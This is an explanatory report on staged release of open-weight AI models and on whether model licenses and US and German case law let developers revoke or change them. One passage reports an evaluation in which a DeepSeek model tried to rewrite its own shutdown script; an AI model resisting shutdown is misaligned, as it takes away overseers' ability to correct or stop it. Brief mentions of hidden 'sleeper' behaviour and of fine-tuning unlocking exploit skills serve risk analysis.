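| 6 months | 88% | 1.3% |
| 12 months | 99% | 0.15% |

On these assumptions, waits as short as those for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 change little. This may understate the value of Z.ai's wait, because its partners were security specialists looking for problems and would probably find more in a day than ordinary customers. But the discovery rate would have to be several times higher for two weeks to reveal as much as three months.

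Each further month also exposes fewer dangerous models than the one before. The first month exposes a danger in 3% of all models, and the fourth in about 1.1% of those that passed the first three. Waiting through the fourth month is therefore worthwhile only if publishing a dangerous model would be at least 90 times as bad as a month's delay. That threshold is easy to meet for a model that might help someone build a weapon, but hard to meet for one that gives bad cooking advice.

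Assuming a constant discovery rate of 30% a month is optimistic, because easy discoveries tend to come first. Suppose half of the dangerous abilities are discovered at a rate of 50% a month and the other half at 10%. The average rate in the first month is still 30%, but after a year the remaining chance of danger is 1.5%, ten times the figure in the table. Malicious users who find a dangerous ability also have a strong incentive to keep it secret.

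Staged release also requires the developer to look for dangers it didn't anticipate. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most developers scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. These developers concentrate on categories chosen in advance, such as biological weapons and hacking. Such a company could host a model for a year and still miss the unexpected dangers that the hosting period was meant to reveal.

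### Dangers that appear only after modification

The calculation fails when the ability appears only after someone changes the weights. Users of a hosted model can't normally do that, so the monthly chance of discovery is zero and the remaining risk stays at 10% no matter how long the developer waits. If half of the dangerous models are of this type, three months of hosting lower the risk only to 6.9%, and even unlimited hosting can't lower it below 5.3%, because 50 dangerous models would remain among the 950 that passed.

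GLM-5.3 shows how much further training can improve a model. Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every gain came from additional training. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks in exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.2 solved 29 within a two-hour limit and GLM-5.3 solved 105. Monitoring how customers used GLM-5.2 would not have revealed the stronger performance. Z.ai has far more expertise and computing power than most people who download a model, so its results don't show what a hobbyist could do, but well-funded groups can download weights too.

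A hosted stage can understate a model's danger even if no one later changes the weights, because users only have access to the model with the developer's filters on. In an evaluation by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of cases with the company's filters on and in 40% with them off, ChinaTechNews reports. DeepSeek's tests without guardrails would reveal this difference. They would not necessarily reveal abilities that emerge through fine-tuning, because removing the filters doesn't change the weights. To find those abilities before publishing the weights, the developer has to fine-tune the model and test it.

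A long hosted stage is good for finding problems that arise in ordinary use, such as GPT-4o's flattery. But waiting alone will not reveal what a determined person could do with the weights, which is the kind of danger for which withdrawal matters most.

### Leaks from limited groups

Unauthorized people can gain access to a model even when it is released only to a small group. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected partners because of the harm it could do if misused. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a handful of unauthorized users had gained access through an outside contractor's systems, apparently within weeks of the limited release. Anthropic said it was investigating.

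However, the intruders had reached a hosted model, so Anthropic could close the route they had used, and they would have no copy to keep using. Meta could not do the same in 2023, when the weights of its LLaMA model, meant for approved researchers, spread online within days.

The chance of a leak grows with the number of laboratories, whether they use hosted access or download the weights. Suppose, again only for illustration, that each of forty laboratories has a 1% chance of leaking in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. The developer can contain a leak of hosted access, but a leak of downloaded weights is an unrestricted release that nobody decided on. A developer that wants outsiders to examine a model before publication should therefore have them work in an environment it controls where it can, as Z.ai did. This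 makes some research harder, because outside experts can't freely modify weights they don't hold.

### Who gets access first?

Limiting access also gives power to the company that chooses who gets it. Its partners, often large firms that already have security teams, can secure their software with the best tools while everyone else waits. Governments can take over the choice, as the US did with Mythos 5 in June. Z.ai objected on defensive grounds when it announced GLM-5.3, saying that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces" and that it wanted an "open shield" as well.

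There is some evidence for this view. Axios reports that when Hugging Face investigated a breach involving OpenAI's models, the guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests for help. The guardrails could not distinguish these requests from an attacker's, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, which has looser limits.

The argument for giving selected users access first is that a general release gives attackers the model on the same day as defenders. Axios reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. But a head start helps defenders only if they have time to fix the flaws they find. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them rated critical or high. It seems unlikely that the people responsible for the affected software could fix that many during a two-week hold.

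Developers can spread the benefits more widely without handing over the model. Z.ai, for instance, lets maintainers of open-source projects use a GLM model to scan their code for bugs. This helps small projects that would never be selected as partners, although the company still decides what to offer and for how long.

A longer hosted stage gives a developer more time to find dangers and defenders more time to prepare, but it also keeps everyone dependent on the developer for longer. If DeepSeek applies its L3 rule, users abroad may be able to access its most capable models only through the company's servers. They would have to send their data to DeepSeek, which could cut them off.

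## When do model licenses allow the developer to end them?

Once a developer has published a model's weights, the license is its main legal control over the people who downloaded them. The license gives the developer little power if the model proves dangerous. Some licenses let the developer terminate the rights of a user who breaks the terms, but the common ones don't list a newly discovered danger as a reason to end the rights of users who comply. Two Canadian lawyers and their co-authors proposed a license in 2024 that would fill this gap. It doesn't seem to have been widely adopted, and in 2026 Google and Meta released new models under a license that gives them less control than their earlier licenses did.

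### Eight licenses compared

MIT, Apache 2.0 and GPLv3 are standard software licenses that predate large language models. MIT is only a few sentences long, while Apache 2.0 also deals with patents. GPLv3, which developers seldom use for weights, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to use the same license.

OpenRAIL is a family of licenses written for AI that allow free use and modification but forbid a list of harmful uses. CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, the one in the table, came with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022.

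The other four come from individual companies. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) covers its Llama 4 models, and Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026) covers the Gemma models that came before Gemma 4. The image-model company Stability AI (2024) has a community license that is free for users with less than $1 million in annual revenue. The Kimi K3 license, posted with the weights on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, is the newest of the eight.

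| License | Expressly irrevocable? | What ends it | Time to cure a breach | Must the user delete copies? | Can the developer change terms or restrict use remotely? | Derivative models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | No | No clause on ending | None stated | No | No | Allowed if the license notice stays |
| Apache 2.0 | Yes | A patent lawsuit over the licensed work ends the patent license only | None stated | No | No | The maker may add its own terms |
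| GPLv3 | Yes, while the user meets the conditions | Breach, automatically | 30 days after a first notice | No | No | Same license if distributed; recipients keep their rights if the supplier loses its own |
| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | Yes | A patent lawsuit ends the patent license only | None stated | No | May restrict violators remotely and update the model | Must carry the same use restrictions |
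| Llama 4 | No | Breach, if Meta chooses; suing Meta over intellectual property in Llama, automatically | None | Yes | No express right | The user owns them; the deletion clause doesn't mention them |
| Gemma before Gemma 4 | No | Breach, if Google chooses | None | Yes | May update the use policy and restrict suspected violators remotely | Must carry the same use restrictions; the user must delete them on termination |
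| Stability AI Community | No, "revocable" | Breach; annual revenue above $1 million for commercial users | None stated | Yes | May update the use policy | Rights to them also depend on compliance |
| Kimi K3 | No | No clause on ending | None stated | No | No | Large hosting companies need a separate agreement for these too |

Only four of the eight licenses clearly allow termination for any breach: GPLv3, Llama 4, the older Gemma terms and Stability AI's license. This only partly supports the common expectation that most licenses let the developer act against users who break the rules. The expectation that few licenses allow revocation over a hazard has better support, since none of the eight mentions it.

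Suppose a hospital runs Llama 4 on its own servers and follows every term of the license. Meta then discovers that the model gives lethal advice about a common drug. Meta can warn the hospital and publish a better model, but the license gives it no grounds to make the hospital stop using Llama 4.

A license that lacks the word "irrevocable" isn't necessarily revocable. The MIT and Kimi K3 licenses contain neither that word nor a termination clause, so whether the developer can revoke them would depend on general contract and copyright law.

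### How far termination for breach reaches

Under the Llama 4 license, Meta may terminate the agreement after any breach, without giving the user time to fix the problem. The user must then delete the model and stop using it. Under GPLv3, by contrast, a first-time violator who corrects the violation within 30 days of receiving notice gets the license back permanently.

Meta's deletion clause does not clearly cover fine-tuned versions of Llama 4. It applies only to the "Llama Materials", meaning Meta's own model and documentation or any portion of them, and users own the changes they make by fine-tuning. Meta could argue that a lightly fine-tuned model still contains its material, because most of the weights are close to the originals.

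Google's older Gemma terms require a user who loses the license to delete derivatives as well as the model itself. The terms define derivatives more broadly than usual, including models trained on Gemma's answers to perform similarly, so the user would have to delete these distilled models too.

Still, termination applies to one user at a time. Anyone who uses Gemma accepts Google's terms, wherever they got the file. If Google terminates the license of a company that has shared its fine-tuned Gemma with a thousand others, those others keep their permission unless they have broken a term themselves. Termination is a reasonable response to one bad user, but it does little about a model that is dangerous no matter who uses it.

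Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" if it reasonably believes that someone is violating the terms. It could do this to a customer running Gemma on Google's cloud. The clause also covers a copy of Gemma on a private computer, but that copy has no connection to Google, so Google has no means of restricting its use.

Developers have hardly tested these powers. Henderson and Lemley (2025) report in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that developers had suspended some accounts, but none had yet sought damages or a court order over its terms of use. Henderson and Lemley also doubt that courts would enforce many of these terms.

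### Changing the rules after release

The older Gemma terms give Google an indirect way to respond to a new danger. They forbid every use listed in a separate policy on Google's website, the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), in which Google reserves the right to update the list. If Google learned that an old Gemma model was unexpectedly good at some harmful task, it could add that task to the list. A user who kept using the model for that task would be in breach, and Google could terminate the license and demand that the user delete the model.

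This only works if the danger comes from a specific use that Google can ban, such as using Gemma to choose drug doses. If the model gave unreliable answers on all sorts of subjects, Google would have to ban nearly every use. It is also unclear whether a new rule would bind someone who accepted the terms before Google wrote it.

Meta's position is weaker because the Llama 4 license doesn't expressly give it the right to change the acceptable use policy that the license incorporates. *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy 2025*, ScanCode LicenseDB's reproduction of the policy, gives a Meta web address for the "most recent copy", which suggests that the policy may change.

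CreativeML OpenRAIL-M comes closest to a forced update because it requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version of the model. That could help if the developer published a repaired version, though a user could reasonably ask how much effort is required if the new version works worse for their purposes. The copyright license it grants is irrevocable, so the developer can press users to update but can't end their permission altogether.

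Stability AI's license has the broadest wording. Landian News' *Stability AI Announces New License Agreement* reported that the license is "revocable" for both research and commercial use. On its own, "revocable" could let the company end the license for any reason, including a hazard. But the license also allows termination for breach, which would be unnecessary if Stability AI could end the license whenever it liked. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, describes revocation more narrowly, as a response to violations.

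Developers can always attach new terms to a new model. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, explains that Moonshot's license for Kimi K2, released in July 2025, added only one condition to the MIT text, which required very large commercial products to display the model's name. For Kimi K3, Moonshot also required any company that sells access to language models and has more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months to sign a separate agreement before using the model commercially. People who already had K2 kept their old terms.

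That separate agreement could matter more for safety than anything in the public license, because Moonshot AI could use it to require large hosting companies to stop serving Kimi K3 if the model proved dangerous. Many people who can't run such a large model themselves rely on these companies. But the agreement isn't required for a company's internal use or for hosts below the revenue threshold, and Moonshot AI presents the requirement purely as a commercial condition.

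### Google and Meta move to Apache 2.0

On April 2, 2026, Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, the first Gemma model with that license. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) explains the change as a way to let people build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service". On August 10, Meta released Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion weights, under the same license, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026).

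Both companies gave up a good deal of contractual control. Google could terminate the license of someone who used Gemma 3 to write malware, because its policy forbade malicious activities. Apache 2.0 has no list of forbidden uses and no general termination clause. Under Apache 2.0, writing malware with the model might still be a crime, but Google could no longer treat it as a breach of its license.

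These companies presumably had lawyers who understood what they were giving up, so the change suggests that they valued the right to terminate less than winning users. The right probably did little for safety anyway, because violators are hard to find and stop. But the license was one of the few places where a developer could have reserved stronger powers for an emergency.

### The Modifiable license

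In *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses*, Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues (2024) point out that software licenses were not written for programs that might reveal a dangerous ability months after release. They cite WizardLM-2, which Microsoft released under an Apache license. Microsoft quickly deleted the model's page because the company had skipped a safety test, but it could not revoke the license.

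Their remedy is a "Modifiable" license, made by adding a clause to an existing one. Its name starts with an M, as in M-MIT or M-Apache 2.0, to warn users. The clause gives the developer three powers together: to make users move to a newer version, to add restrictions on use, and to revoke the license entirely.

The paper sets four limits on these powers:

- The developer must treat users uniformly. It can't revoke the license of a single competitor, or of someone who is suing it.
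- It must act in good faith to prevent harm or legal liability. Wanting to start charging for the model is not a valid reason.
- Anyone who has passed the model on must also pass on the notice and change the license for their own recipients.
- Users get a remediation period, whose length depends on how serious the problem is and how hard it is to switch.

New restrictions also have to be clear enough for users to follow. A ban on "evil purposes" would be too subjective, but the developer could require an assessment of the model's likely effects before anyone uses it.

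The draft wording is looser than these principles. Neither the MIT nor the Apache version contains a remediation period, so users would depend on the developer to grant one. Both versions require users to stop using the model but don't mention deleting it. The Apache version also adds a power to revoke but keeps the word "irrevocable" in the original copyright grant, which a developer would need to fix before using the license.

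A developer may revoke a license to protect itself from liability as well as to respond to danger. Gagnon and colleagues are thinking partly of copyright lawsuits over training data. A user could therefore lose the right to use a safe model because of copyright claims over the books used to train it.

### The gait-analysis example

The paper illustrates the license with a developer who releases a model that analyzes body movement. It is meant to prevent workplace accidents, and one of its features examines how people walk. The developer sets no restrictions on use at first but labels the license Modifiable. Three problems then call for different responses:

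1. The developer learns that people are using the model for mass surveillance, identifying individuals by their walk. It bans this use for everyone, without singling out the groups responsible.
2. It learns that employers are using gait analysis to decide which workers need a break, and that the model puts women at a significant disadvantage. It bans gait analysis and offers services or free software to address the bias.
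3. It finds too many possible abuses, or discovers "sleeper" behavior, meaning harmful behavior hidden in the model that testing missed. It considers revoking the license altogether.

In each case users have 30 days to comply. That seems reasonable for an employer with a biased break schedule, who has a business reason to obey, can turn off one feature and may need time to find a replacement. But 30 days is a long time for a model with hidden malicious behavior, and the paper's principle that the period should reflect the seriousness of the problem would support a much shorter one.

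The surveillance operator is a harder case. The license allowed its use of the model before the change. After 30 days the operator is in breach, but its copy still works. Gagnon and colleagues acknowledge that git, the version-control system behind GitHub and Hugging Face, has no effective "kill switch". Copies don't send data back to the page they came from.

Even willing users may not hear about the change. Notices have to pass through everyone who modified and redistributed the model, and some of those people will have abandoned their projects. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had five generations of descendants. A notice would reach the users of a fifth-generation model about 33% of the time (0.8^5) if each maintainer in the chain had an 80% chance of passing it on.

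The paper suggests that to shorten the chain, users could register for a mailing list, hosting platforms could send automatic notices, and companies could use the scanning tools that already check their software for license problems. A mailing list would reach users directly, but it would make the developer responsible for storing their personal details, and some people would see registration as gatekeeping. The platforms' notices look more promising because they would not depend on each maintainer, though they would miss copies shared elsewhere.

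### Would such terms deter users?

A company may not want to build a product on a model that it could lose at 30 days' notice. Gagnon and colleagues accept that this would deter some users, but reply that businesses increasingly design their products to work with several models anyway, so that they can adopt better ones and avoid depending on a single supplier.

This reply works well for a company that uses an off-the-shelf model to summarize documents, but less well for one that has spent months fine-tuning, since that work may not transfer to a new model. The paper concedes that replacing an AI model takes substantial testing and fine-tuning, more than replacing an ordinary software library.

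How much the risk of revocation deters users will depend mostly on the alternatives. Suppose a company would lose $200,000 if it had to replace a model, and it thinks there is a 2% chance of revocation each year. The expected loss is $4,000 a year, and a noticeably better model could easily be worth that. But if an equally good model is available under Apache 2.0, the company has no reason to take the risk.

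Gemma offers some mixed evidence on whether changeable terms deter users. According to VentureBeat's *Google releases Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0*, use restrictions and "terms Google could update at will" pushed many business teams toward Mistral or Qwen models. Yet by Google's count, people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants by the day Gemma 4 came out, almost all under the older terms. Hobbyists and researchers were probably less bothered by those terms than corporate lawyers were. Neither figure isolates the effect of changeable terms, because the old license had other restrictions that companies disliked.

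Competition now makes the problem worse for developers that want to keep more control. Meta chose Apache 2.0 for Muse Glimmer while trying to win developers back from Chinese rivals, according to *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026). In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) welcomed the "clean" license as an improvement on the "janky" Llama ones. The only developer to adopt a Modifiable license would lose users, while most of the safety benefit would go to other people. This may be the main reason no prominent open-weight developer seems to have adopted one.

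Gagnon and colleagues also argue that revocable licenses could lead to more releases, because some developers now hold back for fear of making a permanent commitment. This is plausible for developers who fear legal liability, but less persuasive for those who fear catastrophic misuse, because the right to tell someone to stop using a model does little to prevent them from building a weapon with it.

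### Can a revocable license be open?

The Free Software Foundation, the American nonprofit behind the GPL licenses, rejects this kind of license. It defines free software by the user's freedom to run, study, change and share a program. It holds that these freedoms are real only if they are "permanent and irrevocable as long as you do nothing wrong". Under this definition, software isn't free if the developer can revoke the license or add restrictions later without the user giving cause.

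The objection is about power as much as permanence, because someone who builds on revocable software depends on the developer's continued goodwill, even if the developer never uses its power to revoke. The Modifiable license limits this dependence by requiring the developer to act in good faith, treat licensees uniformly, and rely on "reasonably demonstrable" assumptions. But the developer is the first to judge whether it has acted in good faith, and a small company that disagrees would have to stop using the model or risk a lawsuit.

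The Open Source Initiative maintains the best-known definition of open source, which has ten criteria. Gagnon and colleagues point out that irrevocability isn't one of them. This leaves some room to argue that a license could still qualify if the developer can revoke it only for everyone at once. It is harder to argue that a license qualifies if it lets the developer add restrictions, because the criteria forbid discrimination against fields of endeavor. A ban on using the gait model for surveillance would violate that rule, even if the ban were sensible.

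So a Modifiable license isn't free in the Free Software Foundation's sense, and a model released under it would probably stop being open source as soon as its developer banned a use. Supporters of the license could reasonably accept this and give up the "open source" label. Llama 4 and the older Gemma models also had use restrictions that the open source definition rules out, and people still downloaded and modified their weights.

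## Have courts let licensors revoke software licenses?

US courts generally treat a software license granted for nothing as revocable, and one the user paid for as permanent unless the parties agreed otherwise. Free public licenses such as Apache 2.0 fall in between, because the user pays no money but the developer may still get something in return. None of the leading decisions involved a licensor who tried to revoke a public license for users who had followed its terms. If a developer tried this with an open-weight model, the users would probably win, though the developer would have a better chance against someone who broke the terms.

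These cases all concern works that copyright protects. It is uncertain whether copyright protects model weights, but suppose for now that it does.

### Why running a model needs permission

Copyright gives the owner of a work exclusive rights, including the rights to copy it, distribute it and make new works based on it. A license is permission to do some of these things. People who already have a program's file still need permission to run it, because a computer copies the program into memory to run it, and US courts count this as copying. In the Ninth Circuit's *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), a case about the online game World of Warcraft, both sides accepted that playing the game made such a copy. Running a model also loads its weights into memory, so once a user's license ends, each further run could infringe the developer's copyright, even though the file still works.

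People who own their copy are an exception, because a US statute lets them make any further copy that is an essential step in running the program. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, treats users as licensees rather than owners if the copyright owner calls the deal a license, significantly restricts transfer, and imposes notable restrictions on use. It found that World of Warcraft players were licensees, partly because Blizzard, which makes the game, allowed only noncommercial play and required players who transferred the game to delete all their own copies.

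By contrast, someone who downloads a model under Apache 2.0 may use it for any purpose and pass it on freely. That person may well own the copy, and if so could keep running the model without a license. But the exception that allows this covers only computer programs, so a court would first have to decide whether model weights are a computer program.

### Free and paid licenses

The distinction between free and paid licenses comes from contract law. A contract needs consideration, meaning each side gives or promises something of value in exchange for what it gets. A license without consideration is bare permission, like letting a neighbor walk across your field, and the licensor can usually withdraw it.

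For software, the best-known statement of this rule is in a footnote to the Fourth Circuit's *Avtec Systems v. Peiffer* (1994). Jeffrey Peiffer worked for Avtec, a company that sold space-related computer services, and wrote a program that simulated satellite orbits. Avtec showed the program to clients, but Peiffer had secretly licensed it to another company, whose sales brought in $197,000. Both Avtec and Peiffer claimed the copyright.

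The appeals court sent the question of ownership back to the trial court. It added that if Peiffer did own the program, Avtec might still have an implied license, one that arises from the parties' conduct. The court wrote that such a license is "necessarily nonexclusive and revocable absent consideration".

The footnote is weak authority for revoking a model license. The judges offered it as guidance to the trial court and took no view on whether Avtec had a license. They were also discussing an implied license, whereas an open-weight developer publishes written terms. Even a revocable license should protect what the user did before the revocation, since the judges treated Avtec's possible license as a defense to Peiffer's infringement claim in the same footnote.

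In 2008 the Ninth Circuit decided a case in which a licensor tried to take his software back. Kevin Gagnon, a freelance programmer (not the lawyer who co-wrote the Modifiable license), had worked for Asset Marketing Systems for four years and written six programs for it. The company paid him more than $2 million, including $250,000 for custom software and computer classes, but they never signed a license. When the company decided to drop him, Gagnon demanded $1.75 million to let it keep using the programs. The following month he told it to remove them from its computers. The company refused to pay or to remove the programs.

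In *Asset Marketing v. Gagnon* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that Asset Marketing had an unlimited license to keep, use and modify Gagnon's programs. Gagnon could not revoke the license because the company had paid for it. The court reasoned that the contract would have been illusory if he could have canceled the license whenever he liked.

The timing of Gagnon's demand also counted against him. The court looked at his conduct when he wrote and delivered the programs, and he had put no limits on their use then. A "belated statement" that the company could not use them after he left was not enough. By the same logic, a developer that wants the power to withdraw permission should reserve it when it releases the model. A company that publishes weights on generous terms and discovers a danger six months later is in much the same position as Gagnon, although its users, unlike his client, haven't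 paid.

Legal scholars still disagree about why an unwritten license can be irrevocable. *Implied Copyright Licenses*, a 2014 working paper from George Mason University, notes that property law generally requires a written grant to make a license irrevocable, and therefore asks whether irrevocable unwritten licenses must really be contracts. This question matters less for open-weight models, whose licenses are in writing.

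### What does a free user give in return?

The best argument that a free public license has consideration comes from a dispute over model train software. Robert Jacobsen managed a group of volunteers who wrote DecoderPro, a program for configuring the chips in model trains, and published it under the Artistic License, an open-source license. Matthew Katzer's company sold a competing program. Someone working on that program had allegedly copied files from DecoderPro and left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and any description of the changes.

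In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the Federal Circuit rejected Katzer's argument that Jacobsen had no economic rights to enforce because he gave his code away. The court wrote that the absence of money "should not be presumed to mean that there is no economic consideration". A programmer who gives away code can gain market share, a better reputation and free improvements from strangers.

Open-weight developers get the same benefits. Google, for example, would have trouble persuading a court that it got nothing from the many variants people have made of its Gemma models.

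But Jacobsen was trying to enforce a license, not revoke one, so the court didn't have to decide whether these benefits would make the license permanent. Consideration also has to be given in exchange for the license, and someone who downloads a model, runs it at home and never reports a bug or publishes a variant has given the developer very little. The user may have promised to keep the copyright notices when passing the model on, and a court could decide that this promise is enough, since US courts seldom ask whether both sides of a bargain are worth the same.

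Relying on the license might also protect a user. US courts can enforce a promise without consideration if the person who made it should have expected others to rely on it, they did, and enforcing it is the only way to avoid injustice. A company that spent months fine-tuning a model because its license was "irrevocable" would have a strong case, but a hobbyist who downloaded the model last night would not. Courts can limit the remedy, so the company might get a year to switch models rather than a permanent right to the old one.

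The word "irrevocable" in Apache 2.0 matters mainly because it leaves no doubt about what the developer intended and makes the user's reliance reasonable. In strict theory, a promise never to revoke still needs consideration, just as the license does. Users of a model under the MIT license, which doesn't contain the word, would have to rely more on custom and on the developer's other statements.

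In their Modifiable license proposal, Gagnon and colleagues state more categorically that open-source contributors cannot retract the permissions they grant "under any circumstance". They cite a user guide from the Open University, not a court decision. They are probably right about the outcome for Apache 2.0, but the law is less settled than they suggest.

### The right to end a grant after 35 years

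US copyright law gives authors one right of revocation that they cannot sign away. Under section 203 of the Copyright Act, an author who granted rights in 1978 or later can end the grant during a five-year window, which normally opens after 35 years. The author must give at least two years' notice but needs no reason. Congress wanted to help authors who had sold their rights cheaply before anyone knew what their work was worth.

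The rule is almost useless for withdrawing a dangerous model:

- It excludes works made for hire, which include most of what employees create as part of their jobs. That probably rules out any model built by a company's staff.
- It comes far too late. For Gemma 4, which Google released in 2026, the window would open in 2061.
- It lets people keep using derivative works that they made before the grant ended, so fine-tuned versions would survive.

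The 35-year rule might also protect users from earlier termination, but courts disagree. In many states, either party can end a contract that has no stated duration. In *Rano v. Sipa Press* (1993), the Ninth Circuit refused to apply that principle to a photographer's license because it would have let him end the license long before the 35 years were up. Two other federal appeals courts disagreed and allowed earlier termination in *Walthal v. Rusk* and *Korman v. HBC Florida* (both 1999).

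The disagreement could matter for licenses that state no duration, such as the MIT license. Users in California would cite *Rano*, but a developer could reply that the 35-year rule doesn't cover works made for hire.

### Conditions and promises

A developer has more options when a user breaks a license term, but they depend on whether the term is a condition or a covenant. A condition limits the permission itself, so a user who violates it is copying without permission and infringes copyright. A covenant is only a promise, so a user who breaks it has breached a contract but keeps the license unless the developer has a right to terminate it.

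Sun Microsystems sued Microsoft over Java, a programming technology that Microsoft had licensed. The license let Microsoft make modified versions as long as they stayed compatible with Sun's other software, and Sun said Microsoft had broken this requirement. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit sent the case back to the trial court, which decided the following year that the compatibility terms were promises. The Ninth Circuit later explained that the license had not specifically made Microsoft's permission depend on those terms.

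Jacobsen's license did better in court because it allowed people to modify and distribute the program "provided that" they documented their changes and met other requirements. Under California law, that phrase usually marks a condition. The Federal Circuit therefore held that ignoring the requirements could be copyright infringement, and sent the case back to the trial court.

The trial court again refused Jacobsen a preliminary injunction, an order for Katzer to stop while the case continued, because Jacobsen had not produced enough evidence of harm. It also threw out his separate contract claim. The case settled in 2010, and Katzer agreed to pay $100,000.

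However, careful wording can't turn every term into a condition. In the World of Warcraft case, MDY sold Glider, a program that played the early levels of the game automatically. Blizzard's terms banned such programs. The Ninth Circuit held that players who used Glider had broken a promise but had not infringed copyright. To infringe, a user must both exceed the license and do something that copyright reserves to the owner, such as copying or altering the work.

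The court borrowed an example to explain the difference. Suppose a license lets you make one copy of a book but forbids you to read the last ten pages. Making a hundred copies would infringe copyright. Reading the last ten pages would only breach the contract, because copyright doesn't restrict reading.

Running a program copies it into the computer's memory. The judges worried that a software company could therefore turn any behavior it disliked into copyright infringement just by making the license conditional on users avoiding it.

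The Ninth Circuit's test makes it hard for developers to use copyright to prevent misuse, since most safety terms restrict what people do with a model. Writing malware with Llama 4 makes the same copy in memory as writing a birthday poem, so a ban on malware is probably only a promise under the test, whatever the license calls it. A requirement to keep copyright notices on redistributed weights could get stronger protection as a condition, because redistribution is one of the owner's exclusive rights.

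Unlike open-weight developers, Blizzard could also block users directly, because players had to connect to its servers. In September 2005, it used detection software to ban most Glider users, although MDY soon changed Glider to avoid detection.

### When termination turns use into infringement

A termination clause can partly make up for this weakness. If Meta ends a user's license after a breach, the user no longer has permission to copy the model. Further copying may then be infringement, even if the original breach was not.

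L-Soft sold mailing software written by Juan Altmayer-Pizzorno. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Altmayer-Pizzorno v. L-Soft International, Inc., et al* (2008), a jury found that L-Soft had breached its contract with him and was liable for copyright infringement on every sale after the breach. The Fourth Circuit's decision is not binding precedent. L-Soft was also selling copies, which clearly requires the owner's permission, so a case against someone who only runs a model privately would be harder. A court that shared the Ninth Circuit's worry might not let a developer use a termination clause to turn any broken promise into infringement.

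The L-Soft case also involved a defense of copyright misuse, which means using a copyright to gain control that the law doesn't grant, for example by forbidding competition. A court can refuse to enforce the copyright for as long as the misuse lasts. The defense failed because a copyright holder can recover its rights once it has abandoned the improper practice and the effects have worn off. A model developer whose license forbids people to build competing models could face the same defense, and might have to drop that clause well before it could enforce the rest of the license.

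### Open-source licenses as contracts

If a safety term is only a promise, the developer has to show that there was a contract. Users don't sign open-source licenses, so they have argued that they never agreed to them.

Artifex, a Californian company, makes Ghostscript, a program that interprets PDF files. Customers could pay for a commercial license or use Ghostscript free under the GPL, which required them to publish the source code of products that included it. Hancom, a South Korean company, allegedly built Ghostscript into its word processor from 2013 without paying for a license or publishing the source code. Hancom stated on its website that it used Ghostscript under the GPL.

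In *Artifex Software, Inc. v. Hancom, Inc.* (2017), the federal trial court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss Artifex's contract claim. At that early stage, Hancom's use of the program and its public statement were enough to suggest that it had accepted the license terms. Artifex could also plausibly claim that it had lost a license fee.

Hancom's other main argument was preemption, the principle that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that protect the same rights. The court was not persuaded, because Hancom hadn't explained why copyright already covered the duty to publish source code. Jacobsen's contract claim had failed partly on preemption, but he apparently never argued that such a duty went beyond copyright.

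That September, the Northern District of California also refused to grant Hancom partial summary judgment on the contract claim. The companies then settled before a final judgment. The case shows that a developer can bring a contract claim over an open-source license, but not that it would win. A developer that offers its model only for free would also find it harder than Artifex did to prove a loss. Henderson and Lemley think that recent trends in preemption may further weaken contract claims over AI terms.

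### What a court could order

Contract and copyright claims lead to different remedies, as the *MDY* and *Artifex* decisions explain:

| | Contract claim | Copyright claim |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the developer can sue | Generally only people who accepted the terms | Anyone who copies without permission |
| Money | Usually the developer's actual loss | Actual loss and the infringer's profits, or up to $150,000 per work set by statute |
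| Other remedies | Possibly an order to keep a promise, such as deleting the model | An order to stop, seizure of infringing copies, legal costs |
| Copying that happens entirely abroad | A state-law claim may still be possible | US copyright law doesn't apply |

Copyright remedies look much better for the developer, but damages can be small. The US Navy installed 3D-viewing software from Bitmanagement, a German company, on hundreds of thousands of computers. In *Bitmanagement Software v. United States*, the Federal Circuit held in 2021 that the Navy's permission to do this was conditional on tracking usage with a particular tool, which the Navy failed to do. Bitmanagement had sought tens of millions of dollars. The trial court awarded $154,400, based on what the Navy would have paid for its actual use, and the Federal Circuit upheld that figure in January 2025. For a model the developer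 gives away, the same method could produce an award close to zero.

A developer that discovers a danger would mainly want a court order to stop the infringement. Since *eBay v. MercExchange*, a 2006 Supreme Court decision on patents, US courts have been reluctant to assume that infringement causes irreparable harm, so the developer would have to prove it. The harm must also be of a kind that courts accept as grounds for such an order.

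In *Garcia v. Google* (2015), an actress received death threats after her performance appeared in an anti-Islamic film, and she asked the Ninth Circuit to keep the film off YouTube on copyright grounds. The court took the threats seriously but refused, partly because they did not harm her interests as an author. A developer that wanted to stop people using its model to design weapons would face the same objection, however great the danger to the public, because copyright law protects the developer's interest in its work. Its case would be stronger if it also showed harm to its own business or reputation.

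### German and EU decisions

German courts accepted automatic termination of software licenses early on. Harald Welte, one of the programmers behind the network-filtering software in Linux, found that Sitecom was distributing routers with this software without following its license, the GPL. In 2004 a Munich court upheld an injunction against the company. Under the GPL, a user who broke the terms lost the license automatically, and the court accepted this as a valid condition in German law. It didn't consider the rule too harsh, because Sitecom could regain the license by complying.

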